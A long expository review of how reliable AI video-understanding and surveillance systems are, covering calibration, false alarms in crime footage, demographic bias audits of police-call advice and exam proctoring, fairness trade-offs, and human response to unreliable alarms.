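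Du and colleagues also measured calibration error, where zero is perfect. To calculate it, they grouped predictions by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. When the model answered each question once, its error was about 0.24 on the first dataset and 0.25 on the second. When they asked each question five times and pooled the answers in three different ways, the error rose to between 0.60 and 0.70 on both datasets.

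Pooling made things worse because it treated agreement among the model's answers as confidence. If the model answers "take bottle" five times, counting votes gives that action 100% confidence, even though all five answers may repeat the same mistake. If the model was overconfident throughout, an accuracy of 16% and a calibration error of 0.60 on the first dataset would mean that its average confidence was about 76%. A robot that acted whenever confidence exceeded 70% would then act often and usually be wrong.

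Two further measures show whether confidence is still useful for deciding when to hold off. Suppose a system makes N predictions and acts only if its confidence is at least τ. Let n be the number of predictions that pass this threshold and k the number of those that are correct. Then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{n}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{selective accuracy}(\tau)=\frac{k}{n}$$

Coverage is how often the system acts, and selective accuracy is how often it is right when it does. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 predictions pass a confidence threshold of 80%, and 12 of those are correct. Coverage is 30% and selective accuracy is 40%. If the threshold rises to 90% and 10 predictions pass, 7 of them correct, coverage falls to 10% and selective accuracy rises to 70%. A designer wants selective accuracy to rise with the threshold in this way, because if it stayed at 40% at every threshold,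 the confidence scores would not help in choosing when to act.

Of the three pooling methods, the one that ranked candidate actions by comparing them in pairs did best on this test. As the threshold rose, its coverage fell fastest and its selective accuracy stayed higher than that of the others. Yet its first guesses had the worst calibration error on both datasets. Both results are possible because a system can be far too confident about everything and still be more confident when it is right. A designer could use such scores by finding a good threshold in testing, but could not treat "90%" as a probability in the expected-cost rule.

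The choice of method can also change how a robot responds to the same clip. In one example, the person was about to close a fridge. With a threshold of 39%, simple vote-counting left three candidates, including the right one, so a robot could have asked which the person meant. The pairwise method left only "remove food", which was wrong. A single answer without pooling left nothing above the threshold, so the robot would have done nothing.

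Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3% is a poor guide to what the best systems can do. It is a light model from 2025, which Du and colleagues chose partly because they had to query it so many times. Systems built for this one task do much better. Wang and Xu's entry (*TAP-JEPA*, 2026) came second in a 2026 competition on EPIC-KITCHENS-100, 0.04 percentage points behind the winner. Even with five guesses, it included the right action only 27.9% of the time, averaged across types of action.

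Larger general models may not close the gap quickly. *NextMe-800* (2026) tested four of them on predicting what came next from a log of a person's 50 most recent activities. Scores ranged only from 0.32 (Claude Opus 4.6) to 0.34 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the choice of model made little difference. Some of the remaining error would persist with any model. A person standing at an open fridge may not have decided what to take, and the best possible prediction then gives each of several items a low probability.

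### Misses and false alarms in crime footage

Most tests on surveillance video use UCF-Crime, a public collection of real footage that covers normal scenes and 13 kinds of incident, such as shoplifting, fighting and arson. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on both kinds of error. The researchers took one frame per second, asked four open models whether each frame showed the crime in question, and then checked 5,909 frames by hand.

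| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP found nearly every crime because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL raised few false alarms and missed three-quarters of the frames in which a person could see the crime. (All four are small models, none of them new, and a single frame hides movement that a video would show.)

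Setting a model to miss fewer crimes makes it raise more false alarms, because harmless acts can look like crimes. In a single frame, for example, a hug can look much like a fight. If a model scores each frame by how much it resembles a fight, some hugs will score higher than some fights, so any cutoff low enough to include those fights will also include those hugs. Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence, such as a sharper picture or more frames, or more relevant training.

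The wording of a question can unintentionally move the cutoff. When Cavasin and colleagues asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA-1.5 gave an uncertain answer for 80% of the frames. Those answers raised no alert, and the model's detection rate with that wording was only 17%.

Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that these models have a normality bias, a tendency to interpret crimes as ordinary behaviour. They attribute this bias to training data in which safe, common scenes far outnumber crimes. To counter it, they pass questions about the video from one model to another, ending with questions specifically about crime. On UCF-Crime, this method raised the F1 score for detecting abnormal videos, which combines precision and detection rate, from 40.3 to 52.1.

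The evidence for Domingos and colleagues' explanation is mixed. They say that ordinary step-by-step reasoning makes the bias worse, but in their own results four such methods improved detection, some only slightly, with F1 scores between 41.6 and 51.7. The same methods did much worse at naming the type of crime. They also give no separate false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how many innocent scenes the models judged suspicious because of the crime-focused questions. InstructBLIP's results show that some models have the opposite bias.

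A model's score depends heavily on the test set-up. Domingos and colleagues' baseline, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, had an F1 score of 40.3. In *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision*, Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on the same collection with a two-sentence instruction, and it scored 90.1. The two teams used different prompts and procedures. A buyer who saw only one of these scores would get a very misleading idea of the model.

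Adding examples to the prompt has equally unpredictable effects. Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, gave four small open models a list of crime categories, then added four labelled pictures. Average accuracy at naming the category rose from about 32% to 36%, but the average false-alarm rate on normal footage rose from 14% to 25%. Gemma-3's false-alarm rate rose from 22% to 69%, while VideoLLaMA-3's fell from 20% to 5%. All four pictures showed a crime or a car crash, which may have made some models more likely to report crimes in normal footage.

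In Borodin and colleagues' tests, adding examples to the prompt mostly made models flag fewer videos. With the short instruction alone, Qwen2.5-VL detected 87% of abnormal videos, and 94% of its alerts were correct. With examples, all its alerts were correct, but it detected only 30% of abnormal videos. There is no safe general rule for how examples affect accuracy, so anyone who edits a prompt has to measure both missed events and false alerts again.

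Training worked better than prompting. After Borodin and colleagues briefly trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 1,610 labelled videos, its detection rate with one prompt rose from 11% to 86%, and 98% of its alerts were correct. But the training and test videos came from the same collection, so the test was easier than working in an unfamiliar building would be.

Protecting the privacy of watched people can also increase errors. Benschop and colleagues tested the four models on clips of fights and ordinary scenes, with and without privacy filters. Blurring faces reduced accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points and raised every model's false-alarm rate by 2 to 10.5 points. Replacing whole bodies with computer-generated ones reduced accuracy by 4 to 11 points. The generated bodies changed slightly from frame to frame, which distorted the movement the models relied on. These losses are a reason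 to test a system with its privacy filter on, but a weak reason to leave the filter out, since even without filters the models raised false alarms on 8.5% to 24.5% of the ordinary clips.

### Reading the room instead of the person

A model can name an action correctly by recognising the setting instead of what the people are doing. *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, a 2019 paper by Choi and colleagues, describes this problem. Most videos of people playing basketball show a court, so a model can learn to recognise the court and ignore the players. A model that relies on the setting in this way will do well on similar videos but fail when somebody dances in a shopping centre. Choi and colleagues tried to correct this by penalising a model during training if its internal features revealed the type of scene, or if it could still name the action with the people masked out.

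*Beyond Scene Shortcuts* (2026) finds that newer models still sometimes base detailed descriptions of actions on the static surroundings rather than on movement. A fluent description of someone "reaching for the shelf" can therefore mislead operators into thinking the model detected that movement. In a shop, such a model could treat a customer as more suspicious for standing near the cosmetics, regardless of what she was doing with her hands.

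Moving a detector to a new camera causes a related failure. Many anomaly detectors learn what is normal from one camera's footage and flag departures from it. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tested such detectors, built on general-purpose image features, across several datasets. They worked well on the camera they had learned from and "not at all" on a different one. A new angle, different lighting or another floor plan can look like a departure from normal.

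*Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (2026) points out that some misreadings are unavoidable because what counts as normal differs between places. A person walking through a doorway is unremarkable in a lobby but may be an intruder in a restricted area. A model that applies the same general idea of suspicious behaviour to both scenes will get one of them wrong. Training a model for each site helps, but then the test results from one site no longer apply to the next.

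### Accident or intention

The right response to an act often depends on whether it was deliberate. Someone on the floor may have fallen or may be exercising, and a packet may drop into an open bag by mistake. *Oops!* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2020) was an early test of whether models can tell the difference, using a dataset of videos in which something goes wrong. People marked when each action stopped being intentional, and models had to recognise, locate or anticipate that moment. The models did much worse than people. The task was probably also easier than in ordinary life, since people tend to share videos of obvious mishaps.

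There is little later evidence, but two examples from Li and colleagues show why the problem is hard. In one clip, a girl takes off a sock and cries because she has just knocked her foot on the ground. The knock lasts only an instant, and two simpler versions of the system missed it and answered that she was getting ready to dance. A text-only model guessed that she did not want to give something away. In the clip of the girl with her hands on the floor, the system's video component gave a score of 0.70 to the reading that she was supporting herself and 0.29 to the reading that she had lost her balance after spinning. The first reading was correct, but a carer might reasonably want to check on a child if there were a 29% chance that she had lost her balance.

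Movement alone carries some information about intent. In a classic psychology test, adults watching animated triangles readily describe one triangle as coaxing or tricking another. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave this test to nine leading models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. The models' descriptions resembled those of typical adults when the triangles moved at random or pursued simple goals. But when the animation suggested that one triangle was trying to influence another's thoughts, the models attributed less intention than typical adults did. Animated triangles are very different from shoppers, but the result fits the pattern in IntentQA, where models got much of their score from context and common sense.

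### What recorded clips leave out

Incidents are usually far more common in benchmarks than in real life. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (2026) reports that 89.5% of its system's alerts were correct and argues that staff could therefore trust them. The system detected 59.3% of thefts and wrongly flagged 7.2% of normal clips. These three figures imply that about half of the test clips showed a theft. In the earlier example of a shop with 10 thefts in 10,000 visits, the same rates would produce about 6 correct alerts and 719 false ones, so about 0.8% of alerts would be correct.

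According to the paper, the system should catch more thefts in live use, because the test showed it only five evenly spaced frames per clip and the theft could fall between them. That is plausible, but even if the system caught every theft, its precision would rise only to 1.4%. The design also includes a first filter that passes on only suspicious moments. Thefts would then make up a larger share of the clips the model examines, but the honest moments that got through would be the ones that look most like theft.

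The false-alarm rate can also change with the footage. In Cavasin and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged 6.4% of the crime-video frames that did not show the crime, but only about 0.07% of frames from 50 entirely normal videos. The first rate is about 90 times the second. Even at the lower rate, a camera that checked one frame a second for a single type of crime would wrongly flag about 60 frames a day.

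Benchmark designers also tend to remove the hardest cases. Li and colleagues kept a question only if all three annotators agreed about it, and Shen and colleagues discarded clips in which something badly blocked the view or nobody could verify the action. This is reasonable, since a test needs reliable answers, but a system watching a real shop will still encounter customers whose hands are hidden behind a pillar. Staged clips can make a test easier still, because a person acting out a theft has no reason to hide it well. In the retail study, one description mentions items that "remain on the table", which sounds more like a demonstration than a shop floor.

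Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. For the girl with her hands on the floor, "clean floor" and "lost balance" both count as wrong, though only the second would prompt a care robot to ask whether she was hurt. A single average also doesn't show whether a system misreads people with darker skin more often. Only trials at working sites can measure how often a system errs there.

Finally, people in a recording cannot respond to the system. Du and colleagues simulated the robot's decisions, so no arm moved. In a real kitchen, a person who sees the arm start towards the wrong cupboard may stop or reach across it. The robot then has to predict a movement caused by its own mistake.

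## Audits of whether errors fall unequally on people

A camera that wrongly flags 5% of honest people overall may wrongly flag 2% of one group and 20% of another. Auditors can look for such gaps by changing one thing about a person and keeping everything else the same, by testing a model's decisions on real footage of different people, or by comparing how often a product in use flags each group.

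### Changing only the skin

Real footage is a poor test of whether skin colour affects a model, because the people filmed also differ in movement, clothing and lighting. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, avoided this problem by using computer animation. They applied recorded human movements, such as jogging, drinking and crying, to digital bodies and rendered each movement with seven skin textures. They used 20 actions, 10 movements per action, two camera positions and three backgrounds, for a total of 8,400 clips.

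The comparison of skin tones used only the camera position and background that worked best for each action, which left 1,400 clips (200 movements in seven skins). Two of the five models tested were dropped because they were close to guessing even on easy clips. A model that guesses changes its answers at random, and an auditor could mistake those changes for bias.

For the other three models, they calculated a divergence rate for each pair of skin tones. Write N for the number of movements, and y for the label that the model gives to movement i in skin s₁ or s₂:

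$$\text{divergence}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\,y_i^{s_1}\neq y_i^{s_2}\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. If 30 of 200 movements received a different label after the skin changed, the divergence rate would be 15%.

All three models changed some labels when the figure's skin tone changed. In one example, a model correctly labelled a lighter-skinned figure as cartwheeling but labelled the same movement by a darker-skinned figure as capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP, the most accurate of the three, had the highest divergence rate for every pair of tones, so a buyer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the model most sensitive to skin tone.

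Băltărețu and colleagues then tested whether any pair of tones caused more changes than the others. Seven tones make 21 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, about one pair in 20 will look unusual by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair when more pairs are compared. Several pairs stood out before the correction, but almost none after it.

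This null result is some evidence that no particular pair of skin tones accounts for most of the label changes, but it is no evidence that skin tone is irrelevant. A model that changed its labels often would still pass the test if it did so equally often between every two tones. The correction also makes modest differences easy to miss. Băltărețu and colleagues suggest that the models may react to appearance in general without singling out a tone, or that the animations may be too unrealistic to expose a consistent bias.

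The divergence rate counts a change from a wrong label to the right one the same as the reverse, so it can't show whether darker-skinned figures get worse labels. It also needs a comparison with some harmless change, such as a different shirt colour, to show whether skin colour affects the labels more than other pixels do. Readers of other findings of no bias, including that of an inquiry into false gun alerts in Maryland schools, similarly need to know which groups the investigators compared and on what measure.

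### Asking whether to call the police

In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) went beyond animated cartwheels and asked three general-purpose models for a decision about real people that could hurt someone. Calacci told MIT News that somebody could soon use off-the-shelf models to watch home footage and call the police automatically.

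The researchers used 928 videos from 2019 that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had shared on its Neighbors app. Each showed one person near a home in the Los Angeles, San Francisco or New York area. Paid annotators recorded what happened, and 39% of the videos showed a theft or break-in. The researchers showed the models up to ten frames per video and asked them three times whether a crime was happening and, separately, three times whether to call the police.

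| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Advised calling the police | Advised calling when the video showed no crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 20% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 46% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 44% | 43.0% |

GPT-4's figures leave out its refusals, which made up 81% of its responses to the police question.

Jain and colleagues call this pattern norm inconsistency, since the models often recommended calling the police when their answers didn't indicate a crime. The expected-cost rule can sometimes justify this as a precaution against an unlikely event. But the recommendation should at least depend on what the video shows, and Claude's hardly did. In neighbourhoods where most residents were not white, it recommended calling the police for 45.4% of videos with a crime and 45.1% of those without one.

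The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer about calling the police for 30% of videos, Gemini and Claude for 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77%. Whether an innocent visitor met a police officer would therefore have depended partly on which model the homeowner used. Gemini treated someone who came to the door and left immediately about as seriously as someone breaking in. All three models were more likely to advise calling the police in videos recorded at night.

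The study's best-known result, on neighbourhoods, is less clear than summaries usually suggest. The researchers didn't tell the models where the videos came from. After adjusting for the activity, time of day, the person's skin tone and gender, and other features of the area, they found that GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to advise calling the police where more residents were white. Claude's answers showed the same tendency, but it wasn't statistically significant. Without those adjustments, each model's false-alarm rate was similar in majority-white and other neighbourhoods. When there was a crime, Gemini advised calling the police in 64.7% of videos from majority-white areas and 51.8% of the rest. On those unadjusted figures, the main inequality in Gemini's answers was that victims outside majority-white areas would have got less help.

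The person's own skin tone had little effect, except that Gemini was slightly less likely to answer "yes" for darker-skinned people and more likely to give an ambiguous answer. Jain and colleagues suspect the effect was small because computer-vision researchers have paid so much attention to skin-tone bias. They warn that auditors who test only for the biases they expect will miss others. In a public trial, for example, cameras detected homeless people as abandoned objects, an error few auditors would have predicted.

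The main advantage of auditing with real footage is that it contains cues no animator would think to include. But this kind of audit can't isolate a cause, because houses, clothing and lighting all vary between neighbourhoods, and statistical adjustment covers only what somebody has recorded. Residents had also chosen to share these videos, often because something had worried them, so the percentages don't apply to everyone who walks up to a door. GPT-4's neighbourhood result rests on only 257 videos because of the refusals.

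### What newer models do

All three of those models are obsolete, and their figures are now a historical record. However, the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still uses GPT-4's answers from the Ring study to illustrate norm inconsistency.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question using text in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, transcripts of invented emergency calls and had them assign each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialist one. As in the animation study, the researchers changed one detail at a time. For instance, a man who left a bag in a subway station had a marker of Muslim identity in one version of a call and none in the other. They collected 19,800 answers in English and Mandarin.

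The added detail hardly mattered when the call described violence in progress, with an average shift of 0.015 of a priority level. The average shift was 0.207 for ambiguous calls, about matters such as loitering or an abandoned bag. All 34 cases in which a model's average priority moved by half a level or more came from ambiguous calls.

Some of the shifts went against what a stereotype would predict. The Muslim marker raised the priority of the abandoned bag by an average of 0.39 levels in English. But when the caller described a man standing near a monument with a backpack, the same kind of marker lowered the priority Claude assigned by 1.67 levels. When a caller had been followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the average priority by 0.22 levels in English. Guey and colleagues think safety training may have dampened responses to race in particular. If so,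 the training may have protected some suspects while giving frightened callers lower priority.

These were written transcripts, so the sizes of the shifts can't be applied to cameras. The pattern is still a reason for caution about intent inference, which is most useful when the action alone doesn't make clear what is happening. A hand moving towards a pocket is ambiguous in this way, much more like the abandoned bag than a stabbing.

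Newer models have also been tested on real police footage, but not for differences between groups. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four systems on 27 recordings from British officers' body-worn cameras. The footage did not support 13.6% of the events that the best system reported, and the system attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. The annotators did not label anyone's apparent race, gender or age. This avoids guessing at strangers' identities, but nobody can tell from the results whether the system wrongly attributes speech to some groups more often than others.

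### Flags in online exams

An auditor can examine a product's records to find out what it does to the people it watches. Yoder-Himes and colleagues did this with Respondus Monitor in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022). The software watches students through a webcam during remote exams and flags possible cheating for the instructor to review. The researchers collected its reports on 357 students in four science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020 and used photographs to group the students by skin tone.

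| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | Share of exam time flagged | Share of time the software detected a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 7.6% | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 3.3% | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 1.6% | 92% |

When the software fails to detect a face, it can register the student as having left the frame, which counts as suspicious. As the last column shows, students with darker skin received an average of 4.79 "missing from frame" flags, against 0.83 for those with lighter skin. That difference accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in total flags. Errors in face detection thus led to suspicion of cheating, without the software needing to predict who cheats.

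Women with darker skin, a group of only 24, had the most flags, 5.6 times as many as women with lighter skin.

The researchers watched the recordings of the 298 students whose videos were still available and found possible cheating by 12, none of them Black. Twelve cases are too few to compare cheating rates and tell whether the flagged students cheated more, and a reviewer can't see notes that a student keeps out of view. But the software had put eight of the 12 in its lowest priority category for review, so its flags weren't a good guide to cheating.

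Lighting may have contributed, because students with medium and darker skin were somewhat more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect. Across the whole sample, however, the position of the light was unrelated to flags. This kind of audit provides stronger evidence of who was flagged than of why, though the cause makes little difference to the student with six flags.

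The study covers one version of one product at one university, and the researchers didn't find out whether instructors treated flagged students differently. University records suggest the worst outcome was rare, since the software's reports were never the main evidence of cheating and supported an allegation in only three cases.

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 images by apparent ethnicity and sex, and found that face detection was still notably worse for Black people. Leaving Black faces out of the training data widened the gaps between groups more than leaving out any other group, so better training data should help.

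Replacing the software with people would not necessarily be fairer. Belzak, Burstein and von Davier (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring*, studied decisions that human proctors made with and without signals from AI. Proctors were less likely to find violations by test takers of similar nationality to their own, and more likely to find them by others. Gender and age made no difference. Decisions based on the AI signals may have been less prone to this favouritism, although the researchers say that this needs more study. (Belzak works for Duolingo, which sells a remotely proctored English test.)

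### When the movement itself is different

An animator can change a figure's skin without changing how it moves. Many disabilities affect movement, so an auditor can't vary those disabilities while holding the movement constant. Instead, the auditor has to check whether the system still labels an action correctly when people do it differently, such as crossing a room with a limp or picking up a packet with a shaking hand.

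An anomaly detector may flag an unusual gait. A tremor moves the wrist keypoint that a pose model passes to the next stage, a tic can resemble a deliberate gesture, and a wheelchair may hide the user's hips and knees. These are reasons to expect mistakes, but how often they cause a false alarm will depend on the system, and somebody has to measure it.

Evidence from online exams is more direct, but it consists of people's accounts, not error rates. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports of false suspicion over fidgeting, looking away from the screen and stimming (repetitive movement that many autistic people find calming). It also includes interviews with 16 US students who had official disability accommodations. Students said they worried that the system would misrepresent them, which made them self-conscious and distracted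 them from the exam. Anxiety also makes stimming and fidgeting worse, so the monitoring may contribute to the behaviour it flags. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are.

Better recognition would not solve every problem, because some of the harm comes from the rules being enforced. Government Technology describes a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, which says that human proctors and software are both more likely to flag disabled students. In one case from the report, a woman taking the law school admission test needed to use the toilet, but her remote proctor refused to let her go, and she clicked through the last section just to finish. The proctor had understood her, and a camera that correctly detected every departure from the room would enforce the same bad rule more thoroughly.

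Disability is hard to audit from a product's records because they usually include few people with any given condition. If software flags two of four students with a tremor, the true rate at which it flags such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Combining everyone with a disability into one group gives a larger sample but mixes people whose movements have little in common. A system that works well for wheelchair users may fail people with tics. Auditors would do better to recruit people with particular conditions and record them doing the tasks the system is supposed to recognise.

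### Why fairness measures conflict

If an audit finds a gap, closing it is complicated because there are several kinds of accuracy, and making one equal for everyone can make another unequal.

In an invented example, 1,000 students sit an exam at each of two colleges, and 100 students cheat at College A and 20 at College B. At both colleges, the same software catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest students.

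| | College A | College B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Honest students flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

An honest student has the same 5% risk of being flagged at either college. But a flag is probably right at College A and probably wrong at College B, so an instructor who treats all flags alike will be unfair to the students flagged at B. For 67% of the flags at B to be correct while the software still catches 18 cheats, it could flag only 9 of the 980 honest students, or 0.9%. Honest students at A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as those at B.

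The reason is in the formula for precision given earlier. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and P for precision, it rearranges to

$$f = d\cdot\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}$$

If d and P are the same for two groups, f has to be higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless there are no false alarms at all. Changing the detection rate provides a way out, but an unattractive one. To keep false alarms at 5% and bring A's precision down to B's, the software would have to catch only 17% of the cheats at A. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) cites a more general result by Chouldechova and others, that no system can equalise false-alarm rates, miss rates and calibration when base rates differ. (A perfect system would be an exception.)

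Which measure should come first depends partly on whose position one takes. An honest student cares most about the false-alarm rate, while an instructor reviewing a flag cares most about precision. Auditors also have to check where the base rates come from, because instructors who look harder at students with more flags will catch more of the cheating in that group.

A single threshold can burden groups unequally even when their base rates are identical. As *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains for face recognition, scores can be distributed differently in different groups, so the same threshold produces different error rates. If honest students in one group tend to get higher suspicion scores, perhaps because the camera keeps losing track of their faces, more of them will score above the threshold.

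In simulated data from Fauss and Choi's *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security* (2025), one threshold gave three groups of honest test takers false-alarm rates of 4%, 13% and 8%. Fauss and Choi, who work at the research institute of ETS, a testing organisation, argue that equality is the wrong goal. A detector that wrongly flags 30% of one group and 35% of another is more equal than one that flags 5% and 15%, but few test takers would prefer it.

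They propose a limit on the false-alarm rate for every group. The designer picks a maximum α and then looks for the detector that catches the most cheats within it:

$$\max\ \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{cheat})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{honest, group } g)\le\alpha \ \text{ for every } g$$

When building the detector, the designer gives more weight to honest people from groups whose false-alarm rates would otherwise exceed the limit, α. The detector never uses a person's group when judging them. With α at 10%, the three groups' false-alarm rates became roughly 8%, 10% and 10%, and the detection rate stayed at about 87%.

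The limit protected the worst-treated group but doubled the first group's false-alarm rate. Because the groups were the same size, the average rate rose from about 8.5% to 9.5%, so the detector flagged more honest people overall. Fauss and Choi acknowledge another objection, that a strict limit may let more cheats through. They reply that a detector may not be ready for use if it can't meet its targets without placing an unacceptable burden on honest people.

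These rates don't account for how often a system checks each person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* therefore recommends that audits measure exposure as well as errors. If a detector wrongly flags honest shoppers in 0.1% of checks, and the checks are independent, an honest shopper checked 10 times a month has about a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, and one checked 100 times has about a 10% chance. A retailer that used the same software in every branch but installed more cameras in poorer districts could pass an audit of error rates per check even if customers in those districts got most of the false alarms.

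## How people respond to alerts that are often wrong

Having a person review every clip before anyone approaches a customer may make a detector with a precision of 8% tolerable, but only if the reviewer examines the hundredth clip about as carefully as the first. Psychologists have tested how people respond to unreliable alarms for decades, mostly with simulators and simple games, and the results give several reasons to doubt that reviewers will stay that careful.

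### Compliance and reliance

An alarm also gives people information when it is silent. In a 2004 article, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. If a cockpit light warns of carburettor ice, a pilot who complies treats the engine as iced when the light comes on, and a pilot who relies on the light stops checking for ice while it is off.

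In principle, each response should depend on a different kind of error. Compliance should depend on precision, which false alarms reduce. Reliance should depend on how often silence is correct, which misses reduce. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of silences that are correct is

$$\frac{(1-b)(1-f)}{(1-b)(1-f)+b(1-d)}$$

In the earlier shop example, only 8% of the alerts were correct, but the system was correct in about 9,890 of the 9,891 cases where it gave no alert. A guard who responded to false alarms and missed events separately would doubt every alert but still get on with other work while the system was quiet. In practice, people don't fully separate their responses to the two kinds of error.

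### Whether false alarms do more damage than misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report behind a well-known 2007 article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some arithmetic to read, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. This happened in half of the 80 scored trials. One group had no alarm, one had an alarm that was always right, and two had alarms that were right 60% of the time. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

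| Alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Always right | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Sensitivity measures how well someone tells real events from non-events. If H is the share of real failures a student reported and F is the share of normal trials the student wrongly reported as failures, then

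$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero is guessing. For someone who makes both errors equally often, 3.03 corresponds to being right about 94% of the time and 2.04 to about 85%.

The students whose alarm tended to go off falsely did worst at the gauge task. Even when the alarm was correct, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, while students with no alarm took 0.91 seconds on the same trials. They seem to have double-checked the gauge each time, yet they still accepted 35% of the false alarms. Students whose alarm tended to miss failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound. Because they kept watching the gauge, they overlooked only 5% of the failures the alarm missed.

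False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that gave many false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But they kept checking the gauge, and they did worse at the tracking task. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as bad.

The experiment was an extreme case, though. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of 80 trials and was right in 40 of those, so students had little reason to trust it: hearing it raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. Each group had eight people, and the two unreliable alarms did not differ significantly in their effect on tracking. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found that setting a cockpit traffic display to give four false alarms for every miss improved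 both accuracy and performance on the other task.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, found the same lopsided effect on trust in a milder experiment. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time. The group whose red cues were right 95% of the time used the green cues, but the group whose red cues were right only 75% of the time ignored them. Making the green cues less accurate had no matching effect on how students treated the red ones. If shop staff behave similarly, a retailer who lowers the alert threshold to catch every thief may save no labour, because staff will keep watching the screens themselves.

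Misses can also reduce trust. Wiczorek and colleagues cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert), while only a larger fall in precision reduced compliance (acting on an alert).

### The 70% claim

A 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon estimated that people are better off without an alarm if its reliability is below about 70%, a figure that is still widely repeated. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies and scored each one 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. They also gave a few scores of 2 or −2 for studies that tested several levels of reliability. The straight line they fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

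Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, checked the figure for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted a standard for software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts. They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, added three others, and replaced the scores with effect sizes (the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation). For an aid with reliability R, their line was

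$$\text{effect size}=7.11R-4.64$$

This crosses zero at about 65%, but that is only weak confirmation, because the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72% and reliability explained only 24% of the variation. There would be no crossing point to estimate without two of the 12 studies, the only ones that found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

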